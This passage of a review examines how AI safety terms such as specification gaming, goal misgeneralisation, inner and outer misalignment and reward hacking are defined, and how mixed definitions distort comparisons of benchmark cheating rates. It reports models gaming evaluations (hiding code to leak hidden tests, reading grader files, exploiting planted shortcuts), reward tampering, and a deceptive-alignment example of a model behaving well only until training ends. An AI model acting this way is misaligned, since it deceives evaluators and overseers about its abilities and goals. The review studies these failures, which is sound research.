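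The team listed as a drawback that this test classifies a failure as specification gaming if even one piece of feedback among millions was bad, even if it had no influence on the result. They also allow for both causes operating together, and five of the accounts they reviewed relied substantially on both.

Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* turns the distinction into a quiz that asks whether the training data were incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. Specification gaming involves incorrect data and competent behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation involves correct data and competent behaviour, and "capability misgeneralisation" involves correct data and incompetent behaviour. The quiz does not name the remaining combination, incorrect data and incompetent behaviour.

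A model's output alone doesn't always show whether a failure is specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. For example, InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, gave detailed instructions when a user asked how to break into a neighbour's house. This is specification gaming if human raters had rewarded answers like it in training, and goal misgeneralisation if they had rewarded only acceptable answers and the model extended its helpfulness to burglary by itself.

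A correct specification is also not quite the same as correct feedback. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming by whether the designers' specification is flawed. Suppose OpenAI had trained its boat only on courses without lagoons, where the targets lay along the fastest route, and the boat began to circle when moved to a course with a lagoon. The specification was flawed because it gave points for targets and none for finishing, which suggests specification gaming. But every reward in training went to good racing, so this is goal misgeneralisation under the 2022 test.

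DeepMind's use of "specification gaming" has since shifted towards what the person giving the instructions intended. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as an AI achieving its goals in a way that the human instructing it did not intend. An agent that edits a user's tests fits this description regardless of the feedback it received in training, so the term is now close in meaning to task gaming.

### Outer and inner misalignment

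Whether the boat counts as outer or inner misalignment also depends on which definitions one uses. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo offers three framings of the distinction and a refinement he numbers 1.5.

Ngo's behavioural framing classifies the failures of a policy that earned high reward in training and is then run in another environment without further training. If the policy acts competently but undesirably there, the failure is an outer alignment failure if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high score, and an inner one if it would give a low score. If the policy acts incompetently, it has a capability problem. The boat that meets its first lagoon after training earns many points, so its failure is outer, even though it would count as goal misgeneralisation under the 2022 test. The CoinRun agent misses the coin and earns nothing,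 so its failure is inner.

This works as long as everyone agrees on how the original reward applies to the new environment. Ngo points out that after a large change there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward function, even if people do the scoring. For example, the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching "the coin", might face a level with three coins. "The coin" could now mean any coin or all of them. If the agent stops after taking the nearest coin, it scores well on the first reading and badly on the second, so whether its behaviour counts as an outer or an inner failure depends on the reading. This problem is worst in environments very unlike the training environment, and Ngo worries most about policies that stay competent there.

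His refinement therefore classifies a failure by what caused the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if the cause was incorrect training rewards and inner if it was inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers could in principle measure how much they would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

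This classification doesn't clearly settle the boat example either. Training never rewarded bad racing, which suggests that inductive biases explain the behaviour. But the boat might have learned something different if it had earned points for finishing instead of for hitting targets, so the rewards may also explain it. Ngo calls the classification rough because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does.

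His cognitive framing defines goals as the policy's internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with how valuable the policy estimates those outcomes to be. After controlling for other features, this correlation remains for final goals but largely disappears for instrumental ones. A policy is misaligned if its final goals match human preferences poorly. Whatever its behaviour, a boat that had learned only reflexes would be neither aligned nor misaligned, because it would have no goals.

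The last framing covers policies that keep learning after deployment. Ngo calls a bad outcome an online outer alignment failure if better rewards could have quickly corrected the policy's goals. If the goals are hard to correct, the outcome has an earlier cause. He sets no limit on how many updates count as quick, and treats 10, 1,000 and 100,000 as points on a spectrum.

Other writers use "inner" for problems with mesa-optimisers and for goal misgeneralisation, and don't always say which they mean. This confusion prompted *Levels of goals and alignment*. Its author would hear someone describe a case of inner misalignment and wonder how they knew a mesa-optimiser was present, then learn that they meant goal misgeneralisation. The post keeps both meanings and numbers them.

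*A misalignment taxonomy* divides misalignment by cause into five inner kinds and two outer kinds. It classes mistakes by human graders as outer misalignment, which includes the case of a chatbot that learned sycophancy from their ratings. CoinRun fits at least two of the inner kinds, an overlap the taxonomy allows. The end of the level was perfectly correlated with the coin during training ("perfect-correlate misalignment"), and the agent's abilities generalised but its goal did not ("overfit misalignment").

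A commenter disputed another of the post's categories, in which a bias in the training updates steers a model away from a correct objective, arguing that this is outer misalignment rather than inner misalignment, as the post calls it. A reply said that almost any failure to generalise can count as a failure to specify the right training, so it is more useful to ask whether the objective departs from what was intended or the AI departs from the objective.

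### Five questions about a case

None of these schemes covers all the terms. The five questions below are a new synthesis of the definitions, and none of the researchers named here has published them as a taxonomy.

1. What is the proxy?
2. Did training optimise the policy for it?
3. Does the behaviour score well on it?
4. Is the situation like those in training?
5. Is there evidence of internal search?

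The table applies them to seven cases.

| Case | Proxy | Did training optimise the policy for it? | Does the behaviour score well on it? | Is the situation like training? | Evidence of internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CoastRunners boat circles in a lagoon | Game score | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| A chatbot flatters users because its preference model overrates flattery | Preference model's score | Yes | Yes | Usually | None needed |
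| A developer picks the top model on a noisy benchmark | Benchmark score | No, the developer chooses among finished models | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| An agent edits tests in deployment | Test results | Outsiders rarely know | Yes | Outsiders rarely know | Written reasoning may show planning |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Reward for reaching the coin | Yes | No | No | None needed |
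| A transformer performs gradient descent on its prompt | Squared error on the examples | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, in the experiments | Disputed |
| An agent rewrites its recorded reward | Recorded reward | Yes | Yes | Either | None needed |

Three of the communities that study these systems would probably use the following terms, although individual authors differ.

| Case | Reinforcement learning theorists | Alignment researchers | Evaluators of language models |
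|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Reward hacking, with a hackable pair of rewards | Specification gaming, outer misalignment | Reward hacking |
| Flattery | Over-optimisation of a reward model | Misspecified-reward exploitation, outer misalignment | Sycophancy, or specification gaming |
| Noisy benchmark | No special term | Regressional Goodhart | Selection bias |
| Edited tests | No verdict without the training reward | Task gaming or specification gaming | Reward hacking |
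| CoinRun | Failure under distribution shift | Goal misgeneralisation, inner misalignment in the broad sense | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Gradient descent on a prompt | In-context learning, or mesa-optimisation | In-context learning, with disagreement over mesa-optimisation | In-context learning |
| Rewritten reward | Reward hacking | Reward tampering or wireheading | Reward hacking |

The boat and the CoinRun agent both do badly by their designers' standards, but only the boat scores well on the proxy used to train it.

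The answers about the score and the situation are most useful for classifying a failure when taken together. A policy that scores well on its training reward in a familiar situation, but not in the way its developers wanted, is exploiting a misspecified reward. A competent policy that scores badly in an unfamiliar situation has misgeneralised its goal. A policy that scores badly even in familiar situations may need more training, a case that *A misalignment taxonomy* calls "underfit misalignment". The disputed case is a high score in an unfamiliar situation, such as when the boat first meets a lagoon after training.

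All the later answers depend on the choice of proxy. The table uses the reward because the designers wrote it down and everyone can check it, whereas observers have to infer the agent's goal. For CoinRun, one could instead choose "reaching the right-hand end", which the agent appears to pursue, and the agent would then score perfectly on the proxy.

### Goodhart effects without an agent, and reward hacking without a search

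The developer with the noisy benchmark selected partly for luck, which can happen even if no model has a goal or a policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a similar example of choosing basketball players by height alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data, as an instance of Goodhart's law. They argue that a strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in, with or without machine learning. An evaluator therefore can't infer what a model is trying to do from a Goodhart effect alone.

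Exploiting a misspecified reward doesn't require a mesa-optimiser either. A lookup table does no searching, but it could list "turn left" for every position in the lagoon, and training on the game's score would favour that table over one that finished the race with fewer points. Hacking a training reward is therefore not evidence that a model searches or plans, and finding that a model does not search is no reason to trust its reward.

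The agent that edits tests is the hardest to classify, because different kinds of training can lead to the same behaviour. It may have earned reward for similar edits or learned the habit by imitating text. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also speculates that correct rewards might teach persistence that later leads to cheating, and that training a model to be eager to satisfy users might do the same, even if the training conversations gave it no chance to cheat. Task gaming alone therefore does not prove that a reward was flawed.

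### A proxy inside the model

A mesa-objective can itself be a proxy for the base objective, which creates a second place for Goodhart effects. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training searches for the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective. The trained model selects the policy that scores best on its own mesa-objective, and the formula assumes that it does so perfectly. Training evaluates only the resulting behaviour and never compares the two objectives directly.

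In one of their examples, a lamp always turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed, and nothing else turns it on. A model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is pressing the button behave identically, so training on whether the lamp is lit cannot distinguish them. The delay provides the information needed to distinguish them, because the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but selection on behaviour does not use that information.

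Training may even favour a proxy because pursuing it takes less computation. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain leads to nearly the same behaviour with far less thought. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that penalising running time would push any mesa-optimisers that arise towards such proxies, though they also expect it to discourage mesa-optimisation.

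In an update to their mapping, Krakovna and her co-author apply the four Goodhart variants at this second level. The names on the left and the examples come from Hubinger and colleagues.

| Relationship to the base objective | Example | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | A network cannot represent the base objective exactly | Regressional |
| Side-effect alignment | A robot wants to sweep dusty floors, so it scatters the dust and sweeps again | Extremal |
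| Instrumental alignment | A robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it vacuums the soil from a potted plant | Causal |
| Deceptive alignment | A model behaves well only until training ends | Adversarial |

The robot with the potted plant fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law well. During training, cleaning the floor caused dust to collect in the vacuum cleaner, but the plant supplies dust without any cleaning. A more accurate reward would not help if no training room contained a plant, because the robot would earn the same reward whether its objective was to clean the floor or to collect dust. Developers would have to add plants to the training rooms or identify the objective by examining the network's internals.

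Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the deceptive case with a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the model's own objective is to reach corner B. The model plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it can go to B in the other three. A model that can predict these outcomes, and whose objective covers later rounds, therefore does better by acting as if its objective were to reach A until training ends.

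Deceptive alignment has been classed as an instance of adversarial Goodhart, in which training performance is the proxy and deployment performance is the goal. The base optimiser relies on good behaviour in training as a sign of good behaviour later, and the model exploits that reliance. Because the mesa-objective can also be called a proxy, a claim that deceptive alignment is a Goodhart effect has to state which of the two proxies it means.

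"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes "suboptimality alignment", in which a model behaves well because it makes a mistake. This category has no counterpart among the four variants of Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence might clean a room because it falsely believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop once it learned the truth. Better understanding can therefore cause the failure, without any optimisation pressure on a proxy.

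### Cases the questions cannot settle

Researchers can disagree about how to classify a failure even when they know exactly what happened. One alignment researcher described an AI system that writes changes to software and earns reward when human programmers accept them. In training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept worthless changes. The researcher asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about this scenario, and a majority called it outer misalignment. In a second version, the system had written useful code only to deceive the programmers, and almost all of them called that inner misalignment.

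These answers conflict because the second version only adds a detail to the first. The researcher also reported that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so the quiz measures first impressions. But discussion does not remove the underlying difficulty. The system scores extremely well if the proxy is acceptance by a programmer, and terribly if it is usefulness as a programmer would normally judge it. The two always coincided in training, so nothing about training determines which one the reward "really" was.

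A similar dispute arises over examples from evolution. *Levels of goals and alignment* presents contraception as the standard example of inner misalignment. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* classes contraception as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. It holds that when the outer optimiser succeeds at its task, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. Contraception is easy to describe using the five questions. People who use it score badly on reproduction, they are in a situation unlike the one that shaped them, and they plan. The remaining disagreement is about whether choosing the training environment is part of specifying the objective.

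*on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* makes a related point with the example of an AI that kidnaps people. For a narrow system, it seems natural to expect that it will learn during training not to kidnap, even if nobody specifies this. For a more general system, people may expect the reward function to rule out kidnapping. Whether the failure counts as inner or outer misalignment depends on how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process.

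When a model never stops learning, it is hard to say which situations are "like training". One participant in the discussion of the software example suggested picking a moment, such as when the system starts to carry out a harmful plan, and treating everything before it as training. The answer can then depend on which moment is picked.

Researchers disagree most about reward tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The defender of the Goodhart mapping called it an outer alignment problem, because it exploits flaws in how developers implemented the base objective. *A misalignment taxonomy* puts a closely related case, a model that pursues the output of a particular reward file, under inner misalignment. Ngo thinks neither the outer nor the inner label fits and gives tampering its own category.

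This disagreement arises because "the reward" can mean either the function as its designers wrote it or the number that the computer records. An agent that overwrites the number gets a high recorded reward but may score badly on the function. A commenter on *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggested drawing the causal chain and marking where the intervention happens. For example, disabling a camera interferes with the observations, while overwriting a stored number interferes with the record. Two researchers could agree on where both interventions happen and still disagree about whether either failure is inner or outer.

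## What mixed definitions cost when findings are compared

Disagreements over what to call a failure matter most when someone combines results from several studies. That person may compare figures that measure different things, draw a conclusion the studies don't support, or miss relevant work that uses a different term.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises how well a model handles software tasks as a 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, in most cases by hiring people to attempt the task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks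 are, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated often. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
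|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A small example shows how the scoring rule produces such a spread. Suppose a model attempts 20 runs on tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 6 and cheats in 8. Its success rate is 30% (6/20) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (6/12) if the 8 cheating runs are excluded, and 70% (14/20) if cheating counts as success. If the curve matched these rates, the horizon would be below, exactly at or above 20 hours, respectively.

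Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for answers it never worked out. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

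All three figures come from the same runs and use the same definition of cheating, which covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Agreeing on what "cheating" means would therefore not have narrowed the spread. A shared definition helps evaluators flag the same runs, but they also need a shared rule for scoring them.

The choice of rule can change how models rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's estimate is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Even the lower estimate leaves the order uncertain, because its interval extends to 40 hours.

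### Rates of reward hacking

Claude Opus 4.5 hacked in 0% of runs in one benchmark, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, hacked in 76.1% of runs in another. Someone who collected these published rates might conclude that Anthropic's models became much less honest in a single release.

The 0% comes from Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, who tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every job had an honest solution. Software replayed the log of each run and applied fixed rules to detect six kinds of exploit:

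- using leaked information
- tampering with code that affects the evaluation
- faking intermediate results to skip steps
- exploiting weak checks on the output
- tailoring an answer to the visible tests
- disrupting the grading

In one task, a model has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a grader metadata file that already listed them and copied the list. Under the rules, reading such a file counts as an exploit even if the model doesn't use it. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. Exploit rates ranged from 0%, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

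The 76.1% comes from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven newer models on three kinds of dataset with planted shortcuts. One kind might contain readings from many devices, each with its own offset that cannot be inferred from the other data. The same devices appear in the training and test data, so an agent can look up a device's average instead of predicting from its features. This improves the test score but fails on new devices. Two language models, which could see how each submitted solution scored on hidden data, judged whether it relied on a shortcut. They classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, compared with 20.8% for Kimi K2.5.

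Prasad and colleagues treat reading the answers differently from how Thaman does. In another kind of dataset, the correct labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50%. Agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models, although the instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the scoring program. The judges were told that reading the labels was not in itself reward hacking, and they found hacking in only 16.3% of these runs. METR's definition includes strategies that the task disallows, so METR would probably have counted more of these runs as hacking. On the other hand, half of the prompts did not forbid looking up a device's average, and METR might not have counted doing so in those cases as cheating.

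Developers also report rates in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with their models. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for impossible coding problems.

| Source | What counts as a hack | Who judges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit, including reading the grader's metadata | Software that applies fixed rules to logs | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
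| Prasad and colleagues | A submitted solution that relies on a planted shortcut | Two language models | 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model |
| Anthropic's system card, as summarised in *Reward Hacking* | Hacking a coding problem that has no solution | Anthropic | 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The jump from 0% to 76.1% is therefore not evidence of a change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The two benchmarks have no model in common and differ in their tasks, rules and judges. The two rates for Claude Opus 4.6, 76.1% and 45.0%, do not contradict each other either, because a model that takes a shortcut when it could have worked honestly is making a different choice from one that faces an impossible problem. It is safer to compare results within one test, such as the system card's rates of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

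Even within one benchmark, the rate depends on which runs a researcher includes. Kimi K2.5 has the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%, close to the 50.0% for GPT-5.4.

Different definitions explain little of the gap between the two benchmarks. Thaman has the stricter rule about reading answers but still reports much lower rates. If Prasad and colleagues had used that rule, their rate for the coin-flip data would have been higher, widening the gap. Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and models.

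*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this view. It tested models on 21 text games with planted flaws, and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little hacking with many honest wins. In *BAITBENCH*, GPT-5.4 hacked in 50.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69.4%. The paper concludes that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Hacking rates varied widely even between games with the same kind of flaw, and this variation would remain if every researcher used the same definition.

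Claims about remedies are just as hard to transfer. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against invalid methods to the prompt, hacking fell by only 6.2 percentage points on average. It fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Reward Hacking*, a prompt against hacking cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more with such a prompt (31.6%) than without one (24.0%) on impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface.

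### Conclusions that the evidence does not support

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the first stage of training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mostly from examples, hacked in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. The benchmark detects only task gaming, not what R1-Zero was rewarded for in training, so these results don't show that its training rewards were flawed, though a reader who takes "reward hacking" in its older sense might conclude that they were. Thaman claims only an association between reinforcement learning and hacking, because the two models differ in everything after the first stage.

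A similar problem arises in a review published in October 2026. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The eight properties include strategic deception, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. Three of the authors rated the evidence that each study provides about a property on three criteria:

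- construct validity, or whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure
- content validity, or whether it covers all the important aspects of that property
- external validity, or whether the results would hold outside the experiment

They rated each criterion as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient, and settled most disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" rating makes the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if a study finds the property, the property counts as "highly plausible" when at least two ratings are reasonable and "weakly plausible" when most are reasons for caution. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

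Uuk and colleagues define reward hacking as a reinforcement learning agent exploiting a misspecified reward. They rate it weakly plausible based on two studies, both of which fit that definition poorly. One is the chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues, who trained no models and so could not show that a training reward was misspecified. In the other, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in environments that were progressively easier to game. The models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of cases, which is reward tampering. Uuk and colleagues note that the two studies examine related but distinct phenomena, yet they cite the studies' convergence as support for their rating. Evidence that models cheat at chess does not confirm that they tamper with rewards, or vice versa.

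The raters disagreed about the chess study too. One considered its construct validity insufficient, while the other two considered it reasonable. Only one other of the review's 75 sets of ratings ranged from insufficient to reasonable.

If the dissenting rater had prevailed, the review would have classed the chess study as speculative. Reward hacking would still have been weakly plausible under the review's rules, because the study by Denison and colleagues would have remained and neither study found evidence against reward hacking. The definition therefore affects the amount of supporting evidence more than the conclusion.

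The studies under review also have bigger weaknesses than poor definitions. Across the 25 combinations of study and property, the raters found construct validity reasonable in seven, content validity in one and external validity in none. Clearer terms would not make an artificial experiment more like real use. Construct validity accounted for three of the four final "insufficient" ratings, but not always because of a vague definition. For instance, in a study of whether models detect that they are being tested, the models may instead have memorised public test questions.

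Goal misgeneralisation is a clearer case of a faulty definition. Uuk and colleagues rate it weakly plausible based on one study, by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Uuk and colleagues say that this behaviour may not be goal misgeneralisation and that the property, as defined, seems to mix several kinds of failure. The 19 studies do not include the CoinRun experiment, which fits the usual definition much better.

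### Work that a search would miss

The evidence that mixed vocabulary makes researchers miss or repeat work is indirect. Uuk and colleagues decided against a systematic keyword search because most of the relevant literature consists of preprints and reports that are not indexed under consistent terms. They expected such a search to miss relevant studies and return many irrelevant ones. Instead, they chose studies from existing surveys and online searches, prioritising influential ones. They acknowledge that this probably favours striking positive results.

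Inconsistent terminology therefore affected how they selected their evidence. But they did not run the search they rejected, so they do not know how many papers it would have missed, or how much of the loss would have come from synonyms rather than poor indexing.

A direct test would start with a set of relevant papers collected by hand. Suppose there are 100 papers on language models that cheat on tests, of which 60 use "reward hacking", 30 use only "specification gaming" and 10 use neither. A search for "reward hacking" would find 60 of the papers, and a search for either term would find 90. Synonyms would then be a serious problem for a newcomer who knew only the first term, but a minor one for an experienced researcher, who would search for both.

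Researchers who use the same term don't always discuss each other's work. In their overview, Prasad and colleagues describe several earlier benchmarks for reward hacking by agents but leave out Thaman's, which appeared about three months before theirs and has "reward hacking" in its title. Thaman's may have been too recent to include.

### What a loose term makes possible

A loose term can group related cases before anyone understands how they differ. Thaman drew on studies of models that learned to exploit loopholes in training and on METR's tests of finished models, which all used the term "reward hacking". Together they suggested that models cheat when cheating is easier than honest work, whatever the setting. Thaman tested this by making the honest solution harder while leaving the opportunities to cheat unchanged. No model's cheating rate fell, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

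*BAITBENCH* shows a similar pattern. Hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes honest prediction easier. The data with repeated devices did not follow this trend, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that the shortcut remained the easiest route there. The percentages in the two benchmarks are not comparable, but the direction of change within each can still be evidence about the same hypothesis. A researcher who insisted on separate terms might not have thought to compare the trends.

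Specialists can also often tell from context what a term means. Thaman explains that *ImpossibleBench* tests whether models fabricate a solution when none exists, while the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests whether they take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. METR defines "cheating" in the same post that gives its figures for Sol. Readers who check such passages are unlikely to be misled by the shared word.

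But other people can leave out the context when they report the results. METR wrote that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with one agent setup, and added that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect such rates. The Decoder reported that the rate was the highest ever recorded among all publicly tested models.

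## Proposals for shared definitions

When a news story or a review leaves out a study's context, readers may interpret the study's terms differently from how it used them. An agreed meaning for each term would reduce this risk, and some organisations publish official glossaries for that purpose. Other researchers propose a common vocabulary of proxies and targets, or ask authors to define their terms in each paper.

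### Official glossaries

NIST, the US standards body, sets out its current taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues hope to establish "a common language", but they describe the definitions as a starting point, and nobody has to use their terms.

In this taxonomy, a privacy failure is something an attacker causes. The list of "privacy compromises" includes membership inference and data extraction, which evaluators also use to test for memorisation, as well as model extraction and prompt extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model or its hidden instructions. An attacker could do either of the last two without learning anything about a person, so the taxonomy also uses "privacy" to mean the secrecy of a company's property.

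Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that come from design flaws when nobody is attacking the system, so their taxonomy doesn't cover the hospital's medical assistant naming Maria's diagnosis to her employer. If the employer had hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal the diagnosis, the same reply would be a privacy compromise through "indirect prompt injection". This scope suits a security engineer, but a hospital that used the taxonomy as its definition of privacy would miss the original leak. The taxonomy also excludes OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which had no attacker either.

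In November 2025, NIST published a page on models that cheat in evaluations. It introduces reward hacking as a training problem in which models settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, but the same paragraph mentions efforts to reduce reward hacking in released models.

NIST's account of cheating is clearer. A solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt did not forbid it and the model did not know it was unwelcome. In one of NIST's examples, agents asked to fix bugs in real software found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. In another, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

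NIST's definition settles one of the differences between published rates of reward hacking. It covers looking up a device's average in *BAITBENCH*, even where the prompt did not forbid it, because the benchmark's designers wanted a model that would work on new devices. But evaluators can intend different things. Thaman counted reading the answers as an exploit, and Prasad and colleagues did not. Both decisions fit the definition, so their rates would still not be comparable.

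NIST warns that cheating can mean an evaluation "is not measuring what we think it is", and calls this a matter of external validity. Uuk and colleagues would instead call it construct validity. Cheating can damage both kinds of validity, but a reader who searches for only one term could miss relevant work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, has a glossary for a wider audience. It has no entry for Goodhart's law, differential privacy or contextual integrity, but it does define two kinds of failure that alignment researchers distinguish:

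- **Goal misspecification:** the specified objective is "an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal" and leads to unintended behaviour.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data "but generalises incorrectly to new data".

The boat that learned to circle during training fits the first definition, and the CoinRun agent fits the second. A boat that trained on courses without lagoons and began to circle only when it encountered one fits both, because its objective was a poor proxy for winning the race and the goal it learned was consistent with its training but generalised badly. The glossary doesn't say whether the two categories exclude each other, so it cannot settle the case on which DeepMind's 2022 test and Ngo's behavioural framing disagree. It also omits the requirement that the system remain competent, which Shah and colleagues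 use to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability.

For other terms, the glossary either records the different meanings or chooses one. In its entry for "alignment", the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, communities or society as a whole. This covers the double meaning that Gekker and colleagues complain of, but does not choose between the meanings. The glossary defines "hallucination" only as inaccurate or misleading information presented as factual, whereas *Rigor in AI* lists other meanings, including content that is absent from the input. If a model summarises an article about Paris and correctly adds that the city is on the Seine, which the article never mentions, the addition is a hallucination in the sense of absent content but not under the glossary's definition.

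### A vocabulary of proxy and target

*EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, offers three terms that apply to both benchmarks and training rewards, rather than defining each failure separately. In the cleaning robot example, the "proxy" is the robot's count of minutes without visible mess, and the "target construct" is the clean office that the manager wanted. The third term, proxy–target divergence, describes cases where the proxy improves while an independent measure of the target "stagnates, worsens, or remains uncertain".

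The requirement for an independent measure is the most useful part. Suppose a chatbot's score from its preference model rises from 60 to 75 during training. The rise alone is not evidence of flattery, but if experts also find that the share of business plans the chatbot assesses correctly has fallen from 70% to 62%, that is evidence of divergence. Ratings from ordinary users would be a poor substitute, because users may reward flattery just as the preference model does. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that shared errors of this kind can make a proxy and a target appear to agree.

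The words "remains uncertain" weaken the definition. If the experts checked only 20 business plans, their results might fit either a rise or a fall in accuracy. The definition, read literally, would count this as divergence even though the evidence is inconclusive.

The developer who picks the top model on a noisy benchmark is another difficult case. In the earlier example, the chosen model scored 4, its expected true quality was 2, and the average model had a true quality of 0. Both the proxy and the target improved, so there is no divergence, even though this is a standard regressional Goodhart effect. *EvalSafetyGap* separately defines a "construct gap" for benchmarks:

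gap = |benchmark score − true competence|

The gap here is 2. A researcher could therefore use the same paper to report a gap or to deny a divergence, and would have to say which they meant.

*EvalSafetyGap* does not claim that its cases are mathematically equivalent, and it does not measure their pressures on a single scale. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to increase a reward, choosing among finished models leaves their weights unchanged, and a public leaderboard influences what companies decide to build. The paper's caution is sensible, since Gao and colleagues had already found KL divergence a poor way to compare just two methods of optimisation.

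The paper also grades the evidence that a study can provide.

| Level | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Measurement symptom | Something suspicious, such as top models with nearly identical scores or judges who disagree |
| Selection association | The symptom occurs together with repeated selection of models on the same score |
| Intervention result | Both the proxy and the target were recorded after a deliberate change, such as stronger optimisation |
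| Mechanistic account | An explanation of how the change affects behaviour, which has survived tests against other explanations |

Only the last two levels support claims about causes. The experiment by Gao and colleagues reaches the third level because they varied the amount of optimisation and recorded both scores. They did not separately test whether the extremal mechanism explained the decline, so the experiment does not reach the fourth.

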